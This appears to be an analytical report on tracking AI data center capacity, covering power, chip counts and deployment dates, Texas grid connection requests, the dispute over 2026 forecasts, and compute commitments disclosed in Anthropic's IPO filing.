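Power is harder to hide than chips. A large AI data center needs cooling equipment so big that it usually stands outside or on the roof, where Epoch AI can see it in satellite images, though some of Amazon's buildings have no obvious fans outside. At Horinger, cooling equipment distinguished the AI buildings from almost identical ones in another part of the campus. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using such images as one way to verify future international agreements on AI. Satellite images don't show which chips are in the racks, so a government without access to the building can check a company's claims about power more easily than its claims about compute.

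Power is the figure that matters for electricity planning. Omaha's fifth building may have ten times the compute of the first, but the utility has to supply about the same power to each. Planners need to know the facility's power demand minus whatever the site generates for itself, and how that number will grow. Quartz reports that developers are designing projects that start at 100 to 300 MW and can expand far beyond that. A utility may have to rebuild its lines if it sizes them for the first phase, or may build lines that nobody uses if it sizes them for the full plan.

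## Deployment timing: from announcement to working chips

A data center adds to a company's computing capacity only once its chips start running, which may be years after the announcement. A site typically goes through eight stages: announcement, land and permits, a request for grid power, construction, power delivery, chip installation, first use and full capacity. The stages overlap at large sites, because a company can run chips in the first building while contractors are still building the last.

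Much of the time it takes to deliver a data center can pass before construction starts. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in the SemiAnalysis post *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. At Stargate Abilene, the first building was fully operational about 15 months after construction began.

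### Announcements, land and permits

Anyone can announce a data center, so an announcement alone is weak evidence that it will be built. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for developers and customers. Energy Abundance promised 300 MW in 2026 at a 5 GW campus called Data City, but SemiAnalysis found no sign of work there in satellite images.

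Readers can also misread a careful announcement. The developer Cloudburst planned a 1.2 GW campus in Texas, with only 50 MW due in 2026. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some public datasets list the full 1.2 GW for that year.

A project becomes more credible as the developer secures land, a power supply and permits. SemiAnalysis considers a project past the riskiest stage when it has at least two of the three. Orders for equipment with long delivery times are also good evidence, because they require deposits. Permit applications are useful, but Epoch AI warns that the plans in them can go out of date.

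Permits can delay even a well-funded project by years. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver a campus in New Mexico to its customer in the first half of 2027. The site was to have two gas power plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas from a new pipeline. In May the federal energy regulator began a full review of the pipeline's route. SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029.

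### Grid requests in Texas

A company that wants grid power for a large site has to apply for a connection, and totals of these applications are easily mistaken for forecasts. For example, the chief executive of ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, told state senators that requests from large power users totaled about 474 GW as of June, roughly 90 per cent of it for data centers (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). That is more than five times the grid's record demand.

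By June, ERCOT (2026) had approved large loads totalling 8,926 MW to energize, or 1.9 per cent of the 474 GW, and had observed a peak consumption of 3,966 MW, or 0.8 per cent. For July, ERCOT (2026) reported 9,456 MW approved and 4,370 MW observed.

The observed figure is the sum of each customer's highest consumption during the month, even if the customers peaked at different times. ERCOT treats it as the approved load that is now operational. But a working data center may not draw all the power it has approval for, so the 5 GW difference between the two June figures is not all due to unfinished or empty buildings. Both figures also include large loads other than data centers.

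ERCOT (2026) broke down the total by stage in its April report, when it stood at 445.8 GW:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed in operation | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The "queue" therefore includes sites that are already running. The last row is higher than the June peak because ERCOT bases it on each customer's highest consumption ever, not its highest in a single month. The first row includes projects whose studies ERCOT reviewed but did not approve.

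Requests have grown much faster than consumption. ERCOT's *System Planning and Weatherization Update* (2025) gives 63 GW for December 2024 and 226 GW for November 2025. The total more than doubled again by June 2026. Over those last seven months, peak observed consumption rose by only 6 MW from the 3,960 MW recorded in November (ERCOT, 2025), though seasonal differences may hide some growth.

One reason for the gap is speculation. Applying costs little compared with building, and a grid connection makes a site worth more to a buyer or tenant. Another reason is duplication. A developer who wants one 500 MW campus but doesn't know where power will be available first can apply at three locations, which adds 1,500 MW to the total.

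A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes both harder. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, reports that applicants must prove they control the site and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. They also pay at least $100,000 for a study, which is trivial for a gigawatt site that costs tens of billions of dollars. ERCOT's first group study of large loads, Batch Zero, sets a more serious test by requiring financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW project.

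ERCOT sorted the requests for Batch Zero in September. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, it excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 GW. It provisionally placed 66.4 GW in the top tier, called base load, and 127.9 GW in a second tier, where the study will determine how much power the grid can supply. The study allocates power year by year for 2028 to 2032, so many of these projects would not get power soon even with a good result.

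A project can be excluded without being speculative. In July most of the excluded capacity had no qualifying study, and some serious developers may have applied too late to get one. But officials expect much of the load never to appear. *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT considers its own demand forecasts wrong because so many data centers apply prematurely. SemiAnalysis estimates that 311 GW of the requests are "phantom" demand. That is close to ERCOT's 321 GW without studies, although the two figures may come from the same data.

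Politics has also slowed connections. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data center projects, and ERCOT paused Batch Zero and new approvals to energize data centers of 75 MW or more. As of 28 November, *Texas Large Loads* had found no public sign that this pause had ended, although the state had resumed issuing environmental permits to data centers.

Before the pause, *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026) projected that about 3.9 GW of large load would energize in the last quarter of 2026. The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Most of that load was presumably due after 2026.

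ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December. It will help outsiders tell serious projects from speculative ones only if developers agree to publish their answers. By 3 December, the developers of only six of more than 400 projects were open to publishing them, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

### Construction, power and chips

Construction is the first stage that outsiders can watch directly. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first land clearing or building work in satellite images, or from local permits. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, so the error in the date is usually small unless clouds hide the site.

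After the roof is complete, workers still have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI assumes this takes 150 days. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch AI delays its estimate of first operation until there is evidence that the equipment is in place.

A campus in New Jersey that DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius shows why the cooling equipment matters. DataOne promised 50 MW by September 2025 and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up quickly, and in September an executive announced that the 50 MW building was about to be delivered. Satellite images from that month showed workers installing rooftop chillers for only 25 MW. They were still installing the second batch on 15 December, and SemiAnalysis estimates that DataOne completed the 50 MW in January or February 2026. DataOne had planned to take four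 months. By this estimate it took 10 or 11, which SemiAnalysis still considers very fast.

Electrical equipment can cause longer delays. In a 2025 survey cited in *Beyond GPUs, AI Companies Are Racing for Power-On Dates*, large power transformers took an average of about 128 weeks (29 months) to arrive. The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* reports that deliveries took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now take up to five years. Five years is a maximum, so the average wait may have changed less than this comparison suggests. Developers can order transformers before they start building.

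Chips may arrive before there is power to run them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that the company may have chips in inventory that it can't plug in because no powered building is ready. Some companies avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Amazon plans to power a campus in West Texas this way at first, and permit documents for the site list 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 5,000 MW.

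At Abilene, enough dates are public to follow the site from the start of construction to full capacity:

| Milestone | Date | Months since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | June 2024 | 0 |
| First two buildings energized, first racks arrive | by June 2025 | 12 |
| First building fully operational | late September 2025 | 15 |
| Second building fully operational | late December 2025 | 18 |
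| Six of eight buildings delivered | by 10 September 2026 | 27 |
| Last two buildings operational (estimate) | about 1 November 2026 | 28 |

Epoch AI also tracks when a site reaches 1 GW of facility power. It estimates that Abilene had 882 MW with six buildings and passed 1 GW when the seventh opened. By these estimates, the site took about a year from the start of construction to first power and another 17 months to reach 1 GW. The dates are approximate because permits and high-resolution images appear irregularly, so a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when Epoch AI first sees that it has passed 1 GW.

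Construction can also stop partway. Microsoft broke ground on its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in September 2023, but paused work on the second phase in January 2025. Epoch AI saw the pause in satellite images and concluded that the phase would take longer than Microsoft had planned.

In April 2026, one building at the site appeared to be operating, a second was under construction, and the third and fourth were still concrete slabs, according to Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter sharply critical of the AI industry. Permits for the third and fourth buildings cover about 719 MW. Forecasts of AI compute that relied on the original schedule would have counted capacity that did not yet exist.

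### What "operational" can mean

Companies use "operational" for different events. Some mean that a site has begun to draw power for its operations, and others mean that the first cluster of chips is online. Abilene could count as operational as early as June 2025 under the first definition, or in September if the first building must be fully working. If the whole campus must be working, the date would be November 2026.

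Large campuses open building by building, so a true statement about one phase can sound like it describes the whole site. In October 2025 Amazon described its Project Rainier campus in Indiana as "fully operational". Where's Your Ed At points out that only seven of 30 planned buildings were running at the time.

The first phase of Fairwater was hard to date despite several public statements. In April 2026 Nadella said the site was "going live, ahead of schedule". The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* then reported that, according to Microsoft, the site was not yet online and start-up work would continue for several weeks. A dataset that used the date of Nadella's statement as the date of first use would be at least several weeks too early.

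"Delivered" can be just as unclear. In May 2026 Where's Your Ed At, citing people familiar with the Abilene site, reported that two buildings were in use and a third was finished but almost empty. Oracle told investors in September that six had been delivered. If both accounts are right, either four more buildings came into use in about four months or Oracle was counting some whose chips were not all working yet.

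Company-wide statements are even harder to check. Nadella said Microsoft "added another gigawatt of capacity" in the first quarter of 2026. Where's Your Ed At could find only about 342 MW at the two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft did not answer its question about whether "added" meant capacity that was active and earning revenue.

The missing megawatts are weak evidence that Microsoft exaggerated, because the company also rents capacity from firms such as CoreWeave and does not announce every site. The newsletter also based its Atlanta estimate on backup generators, whose capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak power. Its question to Microsoft was still a good one, since a gigawatt of finished buildings without chips would add no compute.

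### The dispute over 2026

In 2026 these ambiguities led to a public argument about how much of the year's planned capacity would arrive on time. It began on 24 February, when Wang (2026) estimated in *Data center outlook*, a report from the market data firm Sightline Climate, that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity planned worldwide for 2026 would not arrive by the end of the year. Sightline Climate (2026) counted at least 16 GW in about 140 projects, of which about 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced. Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, so most projects that had not started by February were unlikely to finish by December.

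The claim became stronger as others repeated it. On 1 April Bloomberg applied it to the United States and reported, according to Semafor's summary, that nearly half of the year's projects would probably be delayed or cancelled. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, presented the forecast as something that had already happened, although the article called it a projection. TechSpot presented Sightline's worldwide figure of 16 GW as a US figure.

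Even Sightline's forecast implied growth. If half of the 16 GW arrived on time, that would be 8 GW, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025. A Sightline analyst told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat the previous year's record (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied in June that the claim started from the wrong total. They argue that most of the projects at risk were never realistic for 2026. They expect such early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later, so they would not call them late for missing 2026. They also think Sightline missed much of the real construction. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction for themselves in the United States.

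Sightline's own numbers give some support to this second criticism. Reaching even 8 GW by December would have required about 3 GW from outside the 5 GW that Sightline counted as under construction. Its dataset covers sites larger than 50 MW announced since 2024, so it may omit older projects such as the first phase of Fairwater.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis both expected many of the unstarted projects to miss 2026, so they disagree less about these projects than the headlines suggest. Sightline counted them as planned capacity that would be late, while SemiAnalysis did not count them as planned capacity.

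SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to dismiss other forecasts, because it sells its own data center model to investors and technology companies and advertises it throughout the post. The post's main evidence is that, over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 per cent for hyperscalers' own sites and less than 5 per cent for rented ones. This shows that the forecasts were stable, but not that they were accurate. The post also says that SemiAnalysis "successfully predicted" CoreWeave's 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but in June that forecast could be compared only with the company's guidance, not the result.

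Some large projects did add capacity during the year. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene added six buildings with 618 MW of IT power and that Colossus 2 grew by roughly 600 MW between January and November. Together they added about 1.2 GW, though both belong to companies with far more money than the typical developer on Sightline's list.

The Texas pause came after both forecasts. If it kept offline the 3.9 GW that ERCOT expected to energize in the last quarter, some serious projects will have slipped into 2027 for a reason neither forecast included. Counting the capacity that came online by 31 December could show which forecast of total capacity was closer, but the two firms would have to agree on which projects belonged in the 2026 plan before anyone could calculate what share of it was late.

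## Why the three figures need to be reported together

A site's chip count, power capacity and operational date constrain one another. With all three, an analyst can calculate how much computing a site can do and check whether the figures agree. If one is missing, estimates for the same site can differ severalfold.

### The formulas

Four relations connect the figures, and Epoch AI builds its database of AI data centers on them:

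- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead
- facility power = IT power × peak PUE
- performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip
- working capacity on a date = combined performance of all phases operational by that date

Server power per chip is a whole server's power divided by the number of AI chips in it. The IT overhead is Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for equipment outside the servers. The values below come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much compute the leading AI developers use.

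| Chip | Server power per chip (W) | IT power per chip (W) | H100e per chip | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,275 | 1,453 | 1 | 688 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | not published | 871 (estimate) | 0.66 | 754 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 1,833 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,210 |

Each type of chip needs its own power figure. According to Epoch AI, an H100 server needs 1.82 times the power of its GPUs, compared with 1.53 times for GB200 equipment. Using the GB200 multiplier for H100 servers would understate their power by 16 per cent.

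Huawei's Horinger campus shows why a figure for a site's compute needs a date. Epoch AI estimates that the first building added 19,000 H100e in June 2025, a second added 22,000 by May 2026 and a third added 40,000 by August. The campus therefore had 19,000 H100e at the start of 2026 and 81,000 in the autumn, and another building would bring it to 104,000 in late December.

### Testing one figure against the others

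Readers can use any two of the figures to check the third. Suppose a company says that a building with 103 MW of IT power opened in 2025 with 100,000 GB200 GPUs. Those GPUs would need 209 MW, so the building could run only about half of them. Either the count is too high, the power figure leaves something out, or many of the chips started later. The date can also rule out a type of chip. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, around the end of 2024, so no site could have been full of working GB200s in summer 2024.

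The same test can settle what "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" means if a source reports them in that building:

- 50,000 GPUs need about 105 MW
- 50,000 superchips need about 209 MW
- 50,000 racks need about 7,500 MW

Only the first reading fits the building. The third would require nearly half the combined IT power of all 99 sites that Epoch AI covers.

A chip list can also help show which kind of power a company means. SpaceX, which owns the former xAI's two Colossus sites, put their capacity at about 1.0 GW at the end of March 2026. According to Epoch AI, the sites had 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 250,000 Blackwells by April, including 110,000 of the higher-power GB300. At the specified server power and an overhead of 1.14, these chips need about 830 MW of IT power. That matches SpaceX's figure if SpaceX meant facility power and the peak PUE was about 1.2. If it meant IT power, that overhead would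 have to be nearly 1.4, above Epoch AI's plausible range of 1.00 to 1.35. But SpaceX may also have rounded up, or had more power ready than its chips needed.

Where there is no chip count, spending can help check what a power figure means. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW for the end of 2025 without saying whether this was IT or facility power. Epoch AI calculates that this corresponds to about 1.74 million H100e if it was mostly IT power, and just over 1 million if it was facility power. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending and the rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. This favours IT power, although the bottom of the range is close to the facility power figure.

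These tests work only if the figures come from separate sources. When a company has not disclosed a site's chip count, Epoch AI usually derives it from IT power, so checking it against that figure proves nothing. Epoch AI therefore labels each chip count as a company disclosure or an estimate. Even separate disclosures can agree and still be false, since a company can use the same formulas to make up consistent figures.

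### "1 GW by the end of next year"

Suppose a developer announces "1 GW by the end of next year" and nothing else. A cautious analyst might assume that this is facility power, that the peak PUE is 1.4 and that only half the site will be energized by then. An optimistic one might assume that it is IT power and that all of it will be energized. For compute per megawatt, they could use the ratios for Google's Omaha site, which are 840 H100e in mid-2026 and a projected 2,290 in mid-2028. If both assume that chips fill the available power, they get:

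- low reading: 1,000 MW ÷ 1.4 × 0.5 × 840 = 300,000 H100e
- high reading: 1,000 MW × 2,290 = 2,290,000 H100e

The high reading is 7.6 times the low one, and the true figure could fall outside that range. At Horinger's current ratio of 480 H100e per megawatt, the low reading would fall to about 170,000. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Multiplying the GB200's ratio by 5.4 would give about 6.5 million H100e for a gigawatt. But Nvidia sells these chips, and its figure may not be for 8-bit arithmetic.

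In the table below, the developer fills in the missing facts one at a time. The facts are invented, and each row also includes the facts from the rows above it.

| Fact disclosed | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 GW by the end of next year" | 300,000 | 2,290,000 | 7.6 |
| It is facility power, with a peak PUE of 1.4 | 300,000 | 1,640,000 | 5.5 |
| Three of four equal phases will be running | 450,000 | 1,230,000 | 2.7 |
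| The chips are GB200s | 550,000 | 740,000 | 1.3 |
| 240,000 GPUs will be working | 607,000 | 607,000 | 1 |

The range in the fourth row comes from the IT overhead, which can vary from 1.00 to 1.35. The row also assumes the developer installs enough chips to use all the available power. The chip count removes both uncertainties. At the usual overhead, 240,000 GPUs would need 502 MW of the 536 MW available in the three phases, so the count is plausible.

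The type of chip matters most in this example. If the developer had disclosed only that the chips were GB200s, with an overhead of 1.14, the range would have narrowed to between 430,000 and 1.21 million, a ratio of high to low of about 2.8. Disclosing only the kind of power would have reduced the ratio from 7.6 to 5.5.

Past growth in supercomputer performance has depended as much on the type of chip as on the number. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes a factor of 1.6 a year to more chips and the same factor to faster chips.

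### The smallest useful record

The formulas show which facts a developer would have to publish and which ones readers can calculate. The record can leave out peak PUE and H100e, because readers can calculate peak PUE from the two power figures and H100e from the type and number of chips.

Publishing H100e instead of the chip type would also make the record less useful if analysts later adopt a better measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. The first figure uses a new index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Analysts can apply such an index to old records that list chip types, but not to an old total in H100e.

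Stargate Abilene's first two buildings show what a minimal record would look like. The figures are Epoch AI's for 24 March 2026, except the chip type and count. The type is assumed to be GB200, and the count is calculated from Epoch AI's performance estimate on that assumption.

| Field | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Buildings 1 and 2 | separates working chips from planned ones |
| Status and date | operational on 24 March 2026 | shows when the capacity counts |
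| Chip type and count | 100,800 GB200 GPUs | gives performance |
| IT power | 206 MW | tests the chip count |
| Facility power | 288 MW | allows comparison with utility and permit data |
| Owner | Oracle | prevents double counting |
| User | OpenAI | shows who has the compute |

The entries are consistent. The formula gives about 211 MW of IT power for 100,800 GB200s, within 3 per cent of the 206 MW listed. Facility power divided by IT power gives a peak PUE of 1.4.

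Each phase needs its own entry because a campus can be at several stages at once. On one day in March, Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete but were not fully operational, the fifth was under construction, and the sixth had no chillers. A single entry for the whole campus would either count the unfinished buildings or leave them out, and readers could not tell which.

Entries also go out of date quickly. In early November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site. Later that month, Epoch AI raised the figure to 1,246 MW, which made Colossus 2 the largest site by power as well as by compute.

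The status should distinguish delivered chips from working ones, because the time between delivery and operation varies. The cloud company CoreWeave said installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI. Many GB200 systems reportedly sat idle for months in early 2025 because their racks overheated. Adding a standard three months to every delivery date would have given start dates that were too late for some of these chips and too early for others.

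A site's user may be the hardest detail to identify. Epoch AI names an owner for 90 per cent of its sites but users for only 74 per cent, and some of those names are guesses. Users can also change while the hardware stays the same. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. A record that listed only the owner would still have attributed that compute to SpaceX, whose own AI developer competes with Anthropic.

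### What would remain unknown

Even a complete and accurate record would not show how heavily the chips were used. Epoch AI's estimates for AI developers count the chips available to each developer, including any that are temporarily idle.

Reporting the three figures together would not show how a company divides its chips between training models and serving users, because the same GPUs can do both. OpenAI spent about half its 2025 compute budget on research and development, and Epoch AI used this financial information to infer that roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents went to that work.

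When a company has many products, how it uses its hardware can be more uncertain than how much it has. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 and that Google DeepMind used between 32 and 67 per cent of it. Allowing for uncertainty about the hardware too, the estimate for DeepMind is between 1.01 and 2.55 million H100e. If Google confirmed the 3.42 million, the range would narrow only to about 1.1 to 2.3 million. To narrow it much further, Google would have to disclose how it allocates the chips.

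Meta uses its chips for recommending posts and advertisements as well as for frontier AI work. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which it said it would use to train frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. A record of the cluster would have shown that Meta had enough chips for a run three times that size, but not whether it attempted one.

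## What companies disclose in announcements and securities filings

Most of what outsiders know about companies' compute comes from announcements, where companies choose what to include, and securities filings, where the law requires some of the contents. Announcements are more likely to mention chips and megawatts, while filings contain far more financial information. The table shows which of the three figures each of six disclosures includes.

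| Disclosure | Chips | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's deal with Google, October 2025 | Ambiguous: up to 1 million TPUs of unstated type | Ambiguous: "well over a gigawatt", IT or facility | Ambiguous: some time in 2026 |
| OpenAI's company-wide total | Missing | Ambiguous: 1.9 GW, IT or facility | Present: end of 2025 |
| Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, May 2026 | Partly present: about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs of unstated types | Ambiguous: more than 300 MW, IT or facility | Present: site already running |
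| CoreWeave's power figures | Missing | Present: contracted and active power | Present for active power |
| Broadcom's forecast of Anthropic's demand | Missing | Ambiguous: 5 GW, then 10 GW | Partly present: 2027 and 2028 |
| Anthropic's IPO prospectus, October 2026 | Ambiguous: suppliers and some models, no counts | Missing | Partly present: contract terms and a few delivery dates |

### Announcements

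The public details of Anthropic's deal with Google come close to covering chip count, power capacity and deployment timing. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025), Anthropic would get access to up to 1 million TPUs and expected "well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026". The chip count and capacity are compatible, since a gigawatt divided among a million chips is 1,000 watts each, close to the 871 watts of IT power that Epoch AI estimates for Amazon's Trainium2.

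The two figures for Anthropic, a million TPUs and a gigawatt, may not describe the same hardware. The million chips are a maximum with no date, while the gigawatt is expected in 2026. Anthropic could have a gigawatt running that year and receive the remaining chips later, or never take them all. Readers also can't convert the million chips into H100 equivalents (H100e) without knowing the type of TPU.

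OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure covers the whole company, which let Epoch AI estimate OpenAI's compute more confidently than Anthropic's. A company-wide total includes rented capacity, but nobody can check it against satellite images or permits without knowing which sites it includes and how much of each site's capacity it counts.

The figures for Colossus 1 are easier to check because they describe one site. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* cites a report of more than 300 MW for the site's roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. If they were all H100s, they would need about 320 MW of IT power, which is consistent with the reported capacity.

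SpaceX's IPO prospectus disclosed the price Anthropic pays for computing capacity. Hill reports in *SpaceX IPO filing puts Anthropic’s Colossus bill at $15 billion a year* that the price is $1.25 billion a month for both Colossus sites. Dividing that by the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 gives about $5,700 per GPU per month, which is too high because the payment also covers chips at Colossus 2.

CoreWeave reports contracted power separately from active power, which roughly corresponds to energized power. Reporting both figures shows how much capacity a company can use now and how much more it has secured. If a cloud company with 3 GW contracted and 1 GW of that active published only the contracted figure, readers might credit it with three times the capacity it can use.

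Regular updates of both figures also show how fast a company turns contracts into usable power. If active power grows by 200 MW a quarter, the other 2 GW will take two and a half years, which readers can compare with the company's promises. CoreWeave gives investors guidance on its future active power, so they can tell within months whether it has fallen behind.

Active power still doesn't show which chips a company has, or whether they are all installed.

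### Anthropic's prospectus

To sell shares to the American public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the company to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic set the share price (Anthropic, 2026).

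The October version of Anthropic's IPO filing left the total for compute commitments blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. *Fortune* counted $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* put the total at $782 billion to $807 billion from the same filing. Anthropic then gave its own total of $895.4 billion through 2045 in an amended filing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and raised it to $900.9 billion in a further amendment on 10 November.

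The counts differ partly because the contracts bind Anthropic to different degrees. It must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033, however little capacity it uses. The $120.5 billion for SpaceX is a maximum, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Both newspaper counts also include an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs between 2028 and 2031.

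Anthropic's subtotals also cannot be added together to get a total. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, lists about $265.6 billion in minimum purchase commitments and $321.4 billion in leases that had not started by the end of June, but warns that Anthropic's measures overlap.

An earlier total was a maximum reported as a minimum. In September, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (Reuters) reported from a confidential draft that Anthropic expected to spend "at least" $518 billion with six partners. The six amounts in the article add up to $518 billion only if they include the full $84.5 billion that Anthropic might spend on SpaceX's capacity, and Anthropic could cancel most of that. Without SpaceX and AMD, the total is about $414 billion, or 80 per cent of $518 billion, which matches the share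 that Reuters describes as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

None of these totals shows how much hardware Anthropic will get. Tom's Hardware found no gigawatt figures in the October filing and no percentage split by type of chip. The contracts give some idea of how spending is split among chip types. Contracts specifically for TPUs account for about half of Tom's Hardware's total, but the Amazon contract, worth at least $110 billion, covers Trainium and other hardware without a breakdown.

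For some contracts with missing power figures, the capacities below come from other sources: InterCapital for Amazon, Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out* for the cloud company Nscale, and *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* for AMD.

| Supplier | Amount in the October filing | Contract dates | Capacity from other sources | Dollars per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
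| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | up to 5 GW | $22 billion |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | about 460 MW | $97 billion |
| AMD | more than $20 billion expected | first capacity in 2027 | up to 2 GW | $10 billion |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. Nscale's is ten times AMD's, but Nscale rents out complete systems in a working data center for about six years, while AMD supplies hardware that still needs a building and electricity. AMD's $20 billion may also pay for less than the full 2 GW. Amazon's figure is a minimum payment divided by a maximum capacity, so it is probably too low.

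The table therefore gives no standard rate for converting dollars into power. Anthropic's $900.9 billion would convert to about 9 GW at Nscale's rate and about 41 GW at Amazon's.

### What the money does show

The accounts show roughly how Anthropic divides its compute spending between customers and research, which a chip count could not show. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of this, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier. At least 66 per cent went to training, research and internal use, and free access to Anthropic's Claude models took up to 7 per cent.

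These are shares of spending, not of chips. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool. If it rents expensive capacity at short notice when customer demand jumps, customers' share of spending could be larger than their share of chips.

Spending also roughly indicates when capacity arrives, because Anthropic records the expense as compute becomes available. The expense was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, so it must have been about $3.3 billion in the first. Spending therefore rose by about two thirds in three months. Available compute probably grew a lot too, though a higher price per chip could account for part of the increase.

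According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the payment schedule in the amended filing includes $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027, about four times the annual rate of compute spending in the first half of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic is due to spend about half of the $900.9 billion through 2030.

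A contract may start before all its chips are working. For example, Anthropic's purchase commitment to Microsoft begins in November 2026, but Anthropic can cancel parts of the capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Anthropic began paying SpaceX in the spring and expects full capacity in December.

Cancellation terms can show how far along a project is, which a contract's total value and end date do not. Anthropic has agreed to pay the cloud company Lambda about $41.3 billion under a contract that ends in 2034, but either side can end $34.9 billion of that if Lambda does not secure the lease on a facility in time. When Anthropic filed in October, most of the contract's value apparently depended on a building that Lambda did not yet have the right to use.

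Suppliers' filings sometimes contain clues about how much compute they have delivered. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors describes a credit facility, disclosed in Amazon's latest quarterly report, that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. If Amazon reports that more of the credit is available, it has probably delivered more hardware, though that hardware may not be running yet.

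### What securities law asks for

US securities law protects investors, so the test for disclosure is whether a fact is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. SEC rules require a company selling shares to describe its business, main properties, risks, financial results and significant future cash needs. Accounting rules also require details about leases. No rule specifically requires a company to disclose its number of AI chips or its power capacity in megawatts.

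A $110 billion contract is obviously material to Anthropic's investors because the company has to find the money. The number of Trainium chips the contract covers is less obviously material, since a company can argue that investors need to know what it will owe and earn but not the details of the hardware. The SEC also lets companies redact contract terms in their filings if the terms are not material and the company treats them as confidential.

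Companies have reason to be cautious in a registration statement, because investors can sue over a material falsehood and the company itself has few defences even if the mistake was honest. US law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with adequate warnings, but not for forecasts made in an IPO. Anthropic can prove that it signed a contract and what the minimum payment is, but it would take a greater risk by promising a certain number of working gigawatts in 2028.

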